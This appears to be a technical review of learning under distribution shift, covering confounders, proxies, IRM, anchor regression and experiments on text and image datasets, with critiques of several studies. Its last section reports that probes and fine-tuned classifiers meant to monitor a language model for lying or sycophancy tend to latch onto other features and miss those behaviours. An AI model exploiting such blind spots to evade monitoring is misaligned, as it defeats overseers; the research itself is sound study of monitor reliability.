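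Whether to use the scans therefore depends on what changes between hospitals. A model trained where c = 1 predicts x + 0.5s. As before, it does worse than the x-only model at a hospital where c = −1. But at a hospital where c is still 1 and average frailty is 2 higher, its error beyond e is 1.5, compared with 5 for the x-only model. The text datasets of Grunenwald and colleagues cover only the case where the proxy changes and the hidden cause keeps its distribution.

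### A pooled relation with the wrong sign

A shift in a hidden confounder can reverse the sign of a relation in pooled data, an instance of Simpson's paradox. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a regression in which Y increases with X within each environment, but a line fitted to the combined data slopes downwards. IRM and two other methods designed for new environments behaved similarly.

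The equations that Reddy and colleagues use in their simulations show how this happens:

X = 0.3U + noise  and  Y = X − 2U + noise.

The hidden cause U has a mean of −2 or 2 in the training environments and 0 or 4 in the test environments. If U and each noise term have variance 1, the slope of Y on X is 0.45 within every environment but −1.07 in the pooled data. The pooled line slopes downwards because X is slightly higher and Y is much lower in the environment where U has the higher mean.

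Reddy and colleagues add summaries of each environment, such as the mean and standard deviation of X, as extra features. In this calculation, including the environment's mean of X restores the slope of 0.45, which still differs from the causal effect of 1 because U also varies within each environment. They also add proxies of U, and the table includes a pooled model with 20 of these, each equal to 0.1U plus noise of variance 1.

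| Predictor | Error beyond the noise in Y, mean of U = 0 | Mean of U = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X with its causal effect, slope 1 | 4.0 | 68.0 |
| X with the pooled slope, −1.07 | 6.2 | 36.6 |
| X and 20 proxies of U | 5.5 | 16.2 |
| X and the environment's mean of X | 3.7 | 3.7 |

When U shifts far, the pooled line predicts Y better than the causal effect does, even though the line's slope has the wrong sign. The slope helps prediction because a high X is a sign of a high U, and a high U means a low Y. But it would badly mislead someone who planned to change X. The environment's mean works so well because the equations are linear and X shifts in exact proportion to U.

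### The argument for environment-specific relations

Reddy and colleagues conclude more generally that good prediction under such shifts requires learning relations specific to each environment. According to their theorem, the information that the predictions carry about the label equals the information that the learned features carry about the label within environments, minus whatever the predictor leaves unused. A learner should therefore try to increase the information its features carry about the label within environments.

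The proof has a gap. It combines two inequalities, one requiring the features to be at least as informative within environments as in the pooled data, and the other requiring them to be at most as informative. The theorem therefore holds only when the features are equally informative in both. The example above does not meet this condition, since X explains 4.5% of the variance of Y within an environment and 10% in the pooled data.

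A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose average frailty μₖ varies between hospitals, and a model uses only severity and makes the same prediction everywhere. Its average error exceeds that of separate models for each hospital by at least the variance of μₖ. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for classification. In its setup, the weights on the causal features change with an environment's position on a scale, and the excess error of any additive pooled model grows with the variance of that position.

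A learner then has to find the right relation for a new environment without labels from it. Jiang and colleagues train a separate classifier for each training environment, use unlabelled examples to find the training environments that most resemble the new one, and average the classifiers from those environments. With wildlife cameras, predictions for a new site in a cloudy forest would come mostly from the classifiers for other forest sites. Jiang and colleagues assume that environments that look alike also have similar prediction rules, and the method works only if this is true.

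### Proxies of the hidden cause

Proxies can reduce the need for a separate relation in each environment. Reddy and colleagues argue that adding a proxy of U makes the features more informative within environments, so knowing the environment adds less information about the label. In their causal graph, environments differ only in the distribution of U, so the proxy always reflects U in the same way. In the original scan example, the hospitals differ in how doctors react instead, and adding the scans makes the prediction depend on the hospital when it did not before.

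Even a quite inaccurate proxy can be enough to correct for the shift. Suppose that frail patients stay 10 days on average and robust ones 4, and that a nurse writes "frail" on the records of 90% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones. At a hospital where 20% of patients are frail, 34% of records have the note and the average stay is 5.2 days. Where half are frail, the figures are 55% and 7.0 days. The average stay rises linearly with the share of records that have the note, so an analyst can predict an average stay of 8.8 days at a third hospital where 76% of records have it, without knowing the nurse's error rates. The prediction is correct, because 80% of patients at that hospital are frail. This method requires the two training hospitals to have different shares of frail patients, since otherwise their data would not determine the line.

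Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, extend this idea to proxies that cannot distinguish some values of the hidden cause at all. For example, the nurse's note might not separate moderate from severe frailty. Their method groups values that the proxy cannot distinguish and requires the training environments to mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. There must be at least as many environments as groups, and the lists of proportions must be linearly independent.

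They also require that differences within a group not change the label in ways the proxy doesn't capture. If most frail patients at the third hospital are severe cases who stay 12 days on average, the true average is 10.4 days, but the estimate from the notes is still 8.8. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can't be tested directly.

### When to keep a proxy

Zuo and Wang study a case where either the hidden cause or its proxy may shift. The label has two causes, of which only C₂ is observed, and X depends on both:

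Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise  and  X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

All the variables on the right are independent with variance 1. Since X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, a learner that has both features can estimate the missing cause, C₁. The best predictor from C₂ alone is C₂. With both features it is C₂ + β(X + C₂), where β is the variance of C₁ in the training data divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance of X. Without shifts in training, β is 0.5.

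If the mean of C₁ moves by δ and the noise in X has variance q, the errors beyond the noise in Y are

1 + δ² for C₂ alone, and (1 − β)²(1 + δ²) + β²q for both features.

With β = 0.5, X lowers the error as long as q is less than 3(1 + δ²). A shift in the mean of the hidden cause raises this limit, so X lowers the error over a wider range of q.

| Change in the new environment | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
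|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| C₂ gains noise of variance 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X gains noise of variance 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C₁ gains noise of variance 4 | 5 | 1.5 |

A method that searches for stable features does poorly when the mean of C₁ shifts between training environments. The expected label given C₂ changes with that mean, and so does the expected label given both features. No set of features passes the stability test, so the method falls back on predicting a constant, which is worse than predicting from C₂ alone.

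Zuo and Wang propose environment-adaptive covariate selection, a method that chooses which features to use separately for each environment. It fits a pooled model for each possible set of features. In every training environment, it then measures each model's error and summarises the features, here by their standard deviations and their correlation. A small decision tree learns which set works best for which summary. Choosing a set for a new environment requires only unlabelled examples, because the summary doesn't involve the label.

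The summary works here because the variance of X minus the variance of C₂ is 1 + q, whatever happens to C₂. If there are no mean shifts and β is 0.5, the tree should drop X when this difference exceeds 4. In simulations with shifts in the mean of C₁ and added noise in C₂ or X, the method had an average squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for using C₂ alone. When no training environment contained a shift, the method learned to keep X everywhere and had the same error as the model that always uses both features. It did worse than that model when there were few training environments and the labels were very noisy.

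In the last two rows of the table, no such choice is possible. Added noise in X and added noise in C₁ both raise the variance of X by 4 and change nothing else about the two observed features. If all variables are normally distributed, the unlabelled data have the same distribution in both cases, but a learner should drop X in one case and keep it in the other. Shifts in the mean of C₁ or of X create the same ambiguity. Only labels from the new environment, or knowledge of what is likely to change there, can resolve it.

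A few labelled examples from the new environment may be enough for a learner to choose among linear models already trained elsewhere. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how many it needs. If the training data are plentiful and the features don't shift too much, the number is inversely proportional to the gap in error between the best model and the others. Halving the gap doubles the number, but may quadruple it if the learner simply compares the models' errors on the new examples. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably exploit much smaller gaps with the same number of examples. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment is very different from the training environments.

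### Two applications with modest gains

Zuo and Wang applied their method to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as features and each of 730 days as an environment. Its average squared error was 33.8, about 4% lower than the 35.1 for ordinary least squares. Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of features, predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. The most accurate model, with an error of 30.4, let every coefficient vary with a summary of the day's weather.

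In the second application, they predicted the logarithm of people's income from 2018 US census records, using 51 environments, mostly states. Their method had an error of 0.614, compared with 0.617 for ordinary least squares, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states. The model with varying coefficients did equally well when it learned its own summary of each state. With a fixed summary, its error almost doubled, mainly because Alaska lay far outside the range of the training states. Choosing among fixed models limits such mistakes but also reduces how much a learner can gain from adapting.

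### Anchor regression

A learner can also choose one compromise in advance. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the training data include an anchor, a variable such as the hospital or the date that accounts for some of the variation but is not affected by the other variables. Anchor regression splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains linearly and a remainder. It then minimises

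average squared remainder + γ · average squared anchor part.

If the anchor is the hospital, the anchor part is each hospital's average prediction error. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts a heavier penalty on differences between hospitals' average errors.

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor A is +1 or −1, the hidden confounder H has variance 1, and

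X = A + H + noise  and  Y = X + 2H + noise.

The causal effect of X is 1, but anchor regression gives X a coefficient of 1 + 2/(2 + γ). The table shows the average squared error, including the noise in Y, when a fixed shift replaces A.

| γ | Coefficient of X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
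| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the worst error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts have the same directions as those the anchor causes in training and can be up to √γ times as large. In this example, γ = 5 therefore protects against shifts of up to about 2.24. Ordinary least squares already protects against shifts as large as those in training.

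The coefficient approaches the causal one as γ grows only because the anchor acts on X. Suppose instead the anchor moves H, and X = H + noise. When H rises by 1, X rises by 1 and Y by 3, so a coefficient of 3 predicts the change in Y exactly, and a larger γ moves the coefficient towards 3. At γ = 5 the coefficient is 2.71, and if H shifts by 2, its error is 4.3, compared with 21 for the causal coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise found that the causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every size of shift in H they tried.

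Anchor regression protects only against changes in averages. In the original scan example, the average stay and the average number of scans are the same at every hospital, so the anchor part is zero and γ makes no difference, however much the doctors' reactions vary. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that, whatever the value of γ, anchor regression has a worst-case error well above the best achievable when shifts in directions absent from the training data are large enough.

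### Worst-case and bounded shifts

Using only stable features is safest when the features may shift without limit, but it reduces accuracy under mild shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large. According to Kostin and colleagues, stable-only methods often do worse than pooled training in practice because a learner usually can't identify the stable features from the training environments, and those features may predict poorly even when it can.

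The example with C₁ and C₂ shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that the mean of C₁ may move by up to δ and the noise variance of X may be as large as q. The weight β with the lowest worst-case error is

β = (1 + δ²)/(1 + δ² + q).

| Largest shift δ in the hidden cause | Largest noise variance q in the proxy | Best β | Worst error with it | Worst error of C₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
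| 0 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best weight on X is zero only if the noise in the proxy is unbounded. If the noise is bounded, even a learner that optimizes only for the worst case should use X, and it should rely on X more the further the hidden cause can shift.

A limit on size is not enough if the proxy's relation to the hidden cause can reverse. In the scan example, if c may be either 1 or −1, any weight on the scans raises the worst-case error, even when average frailty also shifts. Using the proxy is therefore justified if we can assume that its link to the hidden cause keeps its direction and weakens only to a limited degree. Training environments can show how much the link has varied so far, but predicting how much it will vary at the next hospital requires a judgement about the doctors and patients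 there.

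## Controlled experiments that vary confounding strength and spread

In a controlled experiment, researchers can set the strength and spread of an unstable feature. The best-known dataset of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019 from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in all three environments, so colour is the better predictor in training but is wrong for 90% of test images.

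The network trained on pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. A rule based only on colour would score 85% and 10%, so the network relied mostly on colour. No rule that uses only colour and shape can exceed 85% on average in training, so the network had probably also memorised some images. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, and a network given greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The IRM network's accuracy fell by about 4 points when the colours reversed, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed deviations from stability mainly at the network's most extreme outputs, where there were few examples.

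Because the experiment used only one strength and one spread, it can't show how either affects the result. Kamath and colleagues used the same rates in their first example with a digit and a colour, and different rates in their second, where the practical version of IRM did worse than pooled training. Any of three changes between the examples could explain the worse result: the colour's average agreement with the label falls from 85% to 77.5%, the gap between environments shrinks from 10 points to 5, and the digit becomes more reliable.

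It also matters how the colour comes to correlate with the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces variants of Colored MNIST that differ in this respect. In one, selection produces the correlation, and the selection rates differ greatly between training and test, but the distribution of the label given the whole coloured image is the same in every environment. A model trained on enough pooled data would therefore be accurate in the test environment too. This means pooled training can succeed even when the correlation between colour and label changes greatly.

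### Three origins of a misleading correlation in text

Grunenwald and colleagues compare correlations that come from a hidden common cause, from an effect of the label and from selection. They use three text datasets, where the tasks are to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covers, and whether an IMDB film description is for a thriller or a romance. Each dataset has between 70,000 and about 101,000 training texts, split into two environments.

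For two of the origins, they insert an extra word before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". In the book reviews, the extra word is "moon" or "sun". When the origin is the label, the extra word matches the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. When the origin is a hidden confounder, the extra word matches the confounder except at the error rates given earlier, 1% and 10%, and never matches it in the test.

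For selection, they use a natural feature, such as a review's star rating or the length of a film description, instead of inserting one. They choose texts so that this feature points to the right label in 70% or 90% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, turns each text into 768 numbers. Its parameters stay frozen, so pooled training and IRM both adjust only a linear classifier that takes these numbers as input. The table shows the accuracies under confounding for validation texts, which resemble the training data, and test texts, which contain the reversed word.

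| Dataset | Pooled, validation | IRM, validation | Pooled, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| IMDB film descriptions | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Across all nine combinations of dataset and origin, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in validation and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points in the reversed test.

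IRM reduced the classifier's reliance on the inserted words but did not eliminate it. In the confounding test, Grunenwald and colleagues scored predictions against the true labels, without the confounder's influence. A classifier that ignored the inserted words should therefore have done at least as well there as in validation. On the book reviews, IRM's accuracy fell from 83.3% in validation to 63.8% in the confounding test.

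The experiment also can't show which origin is hardest to deal with, because the inserted words are not equally informative across origins. Under confounding, the confounder is a copy of the true label in half of the texts. In the other half, Grunenwald and colleagues draw it at random, and where it differs from the true label they often change the recorded label to match. With two classes, the confounder equals the true label in 75% of texts. If they generate it the same way for the test, a classifier that followed only the reversed word would still be right on 25% of test texts, compared with none when the label produces the word. Pooled training would therefore look less harmful under confounding even if the classifier relied on the word just as much.

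The trial runs used to choose IRM's penalty weight, λ, also have two problems. First, λ = 100 was chosen because it gave the best or nearly the best out-of-distribution accuracy in most runs, and nobody could make that choice without data from the new environment. Second, the accompanying text states that IRM always did better than pooled training, but under confounding, pooled training had the higher out-of-distribution accuracy in these runs for every dataset, noise level and λ. On the news articles with 20% label noise, for example, pooled training scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0%.

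The trial results come from a single random seed and are averaged over two correlation strengths. If the main setting was one of the two, averaging can't explain the conflict, because even a perfect score at the other strength would bring the average for news to only 62.2%. The evidence that IRM helps is therefore weaker for confounding than for the other two origins, where the trial runs mostly agree with the main results.

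### Changing the spread or the strength

For words produced by the label and for selection, Grunenwald and colleagues also held the average strength at 85% agreement and widened the gap between the environments, for example to 75% and 95%. They describe IRM as equivalent to pooled training when there is no gap, as the theory predicts. Even a small gap helped IRM, and its out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. Because the average stayed the same, this is good evidence that spread matters separately from strength.

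The confounding sweep is harder to interpret. The word copies the confounder with an error rate centred at 5%, and the stated gaps between environments go up to 18 points. A gap of more than 10 points would require a negative error rate in one environment, so at least part of the sweep must have differed from the description.

Another sweep varies how well the unstable feature predicts the label compared with the rest of the text. Flipping some labels at random before inserting the words makes the rest of the text less predictive, while the inserted word agrees with the label as often as before. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracies from the trial runs for words produced by the label, with λ = 100 for IRM.

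| Dataset | Pooled, no noise | Pooled, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon book reviews | 41.2% | 6.1% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| AG News | 80.7% | 30.9% | 73.3% | 80.5% |
| IMDB film descriptions | 51.6% | 7.5% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

The noise made pooled training rely much more on the inserted word, even though the word's average agreement with the label and the gap between environments had not changed. IRM lost almost no accuracy. But on the news articles without noise, it did worse than pooled training, so a heavy penalty can hurt performance when the text already predicts the label well.

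All of this is easier for IRM with a frozen encoder than it would be if the whole network were trained. DistilBERT already represents much of a text's meaning, so the penalty only has to reweight existing features. A linear classifier with 768 inputs also can't memorise 70,000 texts, which rules out the failures that Wald and colleagues traced to interpolation. An artificial word that appears throughout a text is also probably easier for a classifier to detect than a difference in style or vocabulary.

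Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, trained a whole network, the language model BERT, on natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a marker in front of the second sentence. The marker matched the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker never matched the label, pooled training was 79.2% accurate and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

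Pooled training lost fairly little here because the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did. The model trained without markers was right about 90% of the time, while the marker matched the label in 80% of the training examples. Dranker and colleagues also built a toy task in which 25% label noise made the marker the better predictor. On that task, pooled training got every test example wrong, while IRM got every one right.

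They then varied the strength of the marker in the BERT experiment while keeping the gap between environments at 20 points. The agreement rates in the two environments ranged from 50% and 70% to 80% and 100%. As the strength rose, pooled training became less accurate in the reversed test while IRM's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so IRM's advantage grew.

Dranker and colleagues also varied prevalence, the share of examples that have a marker. IRM improved as prevalence rose and overtook pooled training only when most examples had a marker. They suggest that more markers make the instability easier to detect. But changing prevalence changes both strength and spread. If half of the examples have a marker, its average covariance with the label is half as large as when all of them do, and so is the difference in covariance between the environments.

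### Correlations already present in the text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on an association that already existed in their data, between profession and gender. They used the Bias in Bios dataset, which contains about 397,000 short biographies with each person's profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier wasn't given the person's gender but could infer it from names and pronouns. The share of people who had the gender more common in their profession was 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 0% in the test.

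Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% with pooled training and 78.8% with IRM. Pooled training did worst when the professions were similar. IRM raised accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3% on the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% on the five least similar. Telling a chiropractor from a psychologist is harder than telling a rapper from a nurse, so gender adds more to the prediction for the first pair. On the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, IRM reached 47.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

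The association between gender and profession is real, but Grunenwald and colleagues set its strength artificially by choosing biographies to reach rates of 99% and 80%. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the vocabulary of each profession would otherwise have left gender little influence. In a single run with six professions at once, pooled training was 70.6% accurate on the reversed test, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender. Pooled training on ordinary biographies might therefore do much less harm than the ten pairs suggest.

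IRM's advantage was also small in a test with actors' names. Grunenwald and colleagues put "Morgan Freeman" into some positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" into some negative ones. The inserted name matched the sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. When names appeared in 5% of training reviews, a misleading name reduced the accuracy of pooled training from 75.9% to 57.4%. IRM with λ = 100 dropped less, from 71.6% to 67.1%, but its average accuracy over reviews with no name, a matching name and a misleading name was 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for pooled training. With λ = 10, IRM averaged 74.5% but was much more sensitive to the names.

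The heavy penalty did not make the classifier ignore the names, either. It recognised negative reviews less often when they mentioned Morgan Freeman, but recognised positive reviews more often when they mentioned Adam Sandler. These opposite effects partly cancel when averaged, so a single measure of sensitivity makes the classifier look more stable than it is.

Dranker and colleagues studied two unstable features that already exist in language inference data. First, the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label, for instance because contradictions tend to contain negations. Second, when two sentences share many words, the second is usually labelled as following from the first. To build environments, they trained a model using only the unstable feature. They then mixed examples that this model classified correctly and incorrectly, so that the feature predicted the correct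 label in 70% of the affected examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

For the first feature, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where the feature was misleading, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where the feature was helpful. For word overlap, IRM gained 1.5 points on misleading examples, using a score that weights the classes equally, but this was less than the variation between runs. The misleading examples may also be harder for other reasons. Dranker and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed more often about those for the first feature, so not all of the remaining errors are due to the unstable feature.

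The gains did not carry over to two test sets that other researchers had designed to expose such features. IRM matched pooled training on one and did worse on the other. In the sweeps with smaller training sets, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy, even on the training data, apparently because the network learned to give the same output for every example.

Dranker and colleagues built all their environments around a known unstable feature, and even then IRM's gains on natural data were small. Grunenwald and colleagues cite this work as showing that IRM helps little when natural genres of text serve as environments and more when the environments differ in a known bias, but Dranker and colleagues report no experiment with genres as environments.

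### Image datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of spread on three image datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, spread is the difference between two training environments in how often the colour disagrees with the label. The other two datasets are CelebA and Waterbirds. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the unstable feature is gender. In Waterbirds, the unstable feature is the background. For both datasets, they compared a shared bias of 0.9, which they called low diversity, with a shared bias of 0, which they called high diversity.

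The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

| Dataset and setting | Pooled training | IRM | Gain from IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, spread 0 | 54% | 61% | 7 points |
| Colored MNIST, spread 0.8 | 76% | 84% | 8 points |
| CelebA, shared bias 0.9 | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| CelebA, shared bias 0 | 89% | 90% | 1 point |
| Waterbirds, shared bias 0.9 | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
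| Waterbirds, shared bias 0 | 84% | 86% | 2 points |

Zhou and colleagues read the higher accuracies in the second setting of each dataset as evidence that diversity helps. The last column does not support this. On Colored MNIST, IRM gained almost as much at zero spread as at a spread of 0.8, even though by their own theory, comparing environments can't reveal that the colour is unstable when the spread is zero. The 7-point gain is too large to be chance, given how little the results varied across the five runs.

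The gain must therefore come from something other than spread. The penalty may act as ordinary regularisation and shift weight towards the better predictor, which in these data may be the shape. A model given only grey images reached 93% out-of-distribution accuracy, which would be impossible if 25% of the test labels were wrong, as they are in the original Colored MNIST. With cleaner labels, the shape predicts the label much better than it did in the 2019 experiment, so a learner might favour it without comparing environments.

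Another problem with comparing the two levels of spread is that the wider spread also weakens the average correlation between colour and label. The rates of disagreement can differ by 80 points only if they are something like 10% and 90%, or 0% and 80%. The colour then agrees with the label in 40% to 60% of images on average, so it is almost useless for pooled training. This probably explains most of the rise in pooled accuracy from 54% to 76%, since pooled training doesn't use the environment labels. The change in IRM's gain from 7 to 8 points is negligible compared with that 22-point rise.

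On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the shared bias is gone, so these experiments vary strength rather than spread. Without that bias, pooled training suffers less and IRM has less room to improve on it, as the table shows. If the environments had become more informative at the same strength, IRM's gain should have grown. Group DRO, which is given the subgroups and minimises the largest error among them, did slightly better than IRM in all four settings.

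Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of data on Colored MNIST at a spread of 0.4. With 500 training images, accuracy was 69.0% for pooled training, 72.0% for IRM and 82.0% for a model trained only on grey images. A fourth method, trained on coloured images with an explicit instruction to suppress colour, reached 74.5%. Specifying which feature to suppress therefore closed only a quarter of the gap between IRM and the grey model. Most of IRM's shortfall with so few images must have another cause, such as the difficulty of learning shapes from coloured input. With 2,000 images, all four methods reached between 90% and 93%.

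### A design that would separate strength and spread

The experiments so far each cover a small part of the question.

| Experiment | Average strength | Spread | Training environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, Colored MNIST | fixed | fixed | 2 |
| Grunenwald and colleagues, gap sweep | fixed | varied | 2 |
| Dranker and colleagues, strength sweep | varied | fixed | 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Colored MNIST | near zero at the largest spread | varied | not varied |
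| Zhou and colleagues, CelebA and Waterbirds | varied | not set separately | not varied |

The gap sweep and the strength sweep use different tasks and networks, so comparing them can't show whether a given spread helps more when the confounding is strong. Testing that would require a grid in which strength, spread and the number of environments vary independently. None of these studies ran one, and apparently nobody else has either. In the simulations described earlier, Rosenfeld and colleagues varied the number of environments and Xu and colleagues varied the spread, but neither group crossed that factor with the other two.

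The range of such a grid is limited because agreement rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. With two environments and an average agreement of 85%, the gap can be at most 30 points. A gap of 80 points forces the average to lie between 40% and 60%, which is how strength and spread came to vary together in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. A grid could combine each of the averages 60%, 70% and 80% with gaps of 0, 10 and 20 points. A feature without such limits, like the number of scans in the hospital example, would allow a wider grid.

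Adding environments should not change the average or the variance of the rates. For example, two environments with rates of 60% and 80% could be replaced by four with evenly spaced rates of 56.6%, 65.5%, 74.5% and 83.4%, which have the same average (70%) and variance. The total number of images should also stay the same, or a benefit of more data could look like a benefit of more environments. The images would also need several unstable features, such as the colours of the digit, the background and a frame. With only one such feature, two environments can already be enough, so adding more might make no difference.

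Experimenters can use pooled training to check the design. With equally large environments and one unstable feature, the accuracy of pooled training in a given test environment depends only on the feature's average agreement, so changing only the spread should not affect it. If accuracy rises with the spread, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, something else has changed too. The same holds for several unstable features if the experimenter also keeps their correlations with each other constant in the combined data.

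The grid also needs a baseline for IRM. An experimenter could rerun IRM on the same examples with the environment labels shuffled, which removes the spread, apart from chance differences, without changing the strength. Any gain that remains must come from regularisation or tuning. Only the additional gain with the true labels would be evidence that IRM had used the differences between environments. If the gain at zero spread is the right baseline for Zhou and colleagues' Colored MNIST experiment, 1 of the 8 points gained at a spread of 0.8 is additional.

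## Experiments on language models and agents with fully confounded features

In most of the experiments so far, some training examples broke the misleading pattern, but under full confounding none do. Suppose a classifier is trained on Spanish computer code labeled X and English prose labeled Y. The label could stand for the language or the kind of text, and both rules fit every example. Dividing the data into environments doesn't help, because both rules fit equally well in each one. Which rule the classifier learns depends on the learner itself, and only a test on Spanish prose or English code can show which it learned.

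### Contests between text features

In 2026, a researcher ran such tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The researcher chose 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, hedged or confident, and lying or truthful. In 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features, the values could be combined in all four ways. For each of these pairs, the researcher trained a classifier on two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose, and its answers on the other two showed which feature it followed. The researcher also trained in the other direction, on Spanish prose and English code in this example, which brought the total to 1,326 tests. One language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features.

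The experiments used two main kinds of classifier. One was the whole model, fine-tuned to answer X or Y. The other was a probe, a linear classifier fitted to the unchanged model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), averaged over the passage. The researcher measured the margin of each contest between features in log-odds, where a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. When trained on Spanish code and English prose, the fine-tuned model classified passages by language rather than by whether they were code.

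The researcher then gave each feature a strength, a single number similar to a chess rating, and chose the strengths so that the difference between any two was as close as possible to the margin between those features. A feature with a strength of 9 should beat one with a strength of 3 by a margin of about 6, or odds of 400 to 1. To test the strengths, the researcher refitted them without one pair and predicted that pair's result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. This is good evidence that one number per feature captures most of what determines the results, but both features in the omitted pair had been in many other contests. The test doesn't show that anyone could predict a new feature's strength without running contests for it.

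For probes, a short calculation explains why ratings work. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts them by b and prose by −b. The two training classes then differ along the direction a + b, and a simple probe scores new passages along that direction. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is proportional to

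(a − b)·(a + b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

If language shifts the activations more than code does, the score is positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. A feature's strength is therefore roughly the squared size of its shift. The measured shifts predicted feature strengths well for probes but less well for fine-tuning. Probes and fine-tuning also ranked the features somewhat differently (rank correlation 0.63), so a feature that is stronger than another in a probe can be weaker in fine-tuning.

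### Weak features and how to help them

Spanish and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This matters when training a classifier to monitor a language model. If every sycophantic reply in the training data answers a user seeking validation, the classifier may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

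A passage counted as a lie if it had a single false sentence, whereas Spanish affects every word. To test whether lying seemed weak only for this reason, the researcher made the losing features more intense, for instance by making every sentence false. This moved the fine-tuned classifiers towards the losing feature by 3.7 on average and the probes by only 0.22, while decisive margins were often between 5 and 20. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, a fine-tuned classifier was given a calm passage about the tides in which everything was false. It still classified the passage by tone, at odds of about 270 to 1.

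Naming the intended feature in the prompt helped more. An instruction to classify only by the named feature, such as the number of specific figures, and ignore everything else usually shifted fine-tuning towards that feature, including in most cases where the model had favoured the other one. Probes changed little, even though the model processed the instruction before the passage. Some of the strongest features became weaker when named. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked well even for lying, and harmful advice became a much stronger feature in fine-tuning, so the weakness of these features depends partly on model size.

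A single rating also can't explain why reversing the correlation sometimes changed which feature the model learned. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but confidence when confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy. Pairing sycophancy with hedging gave a similar reversal. These reversals were more common for features whose activations overlapped, but the researcher found no reliable way to predict them. Reversals almost never happened with probes, as the calculation above would suggest, because training on a − b and testing on a + b gives the same score.

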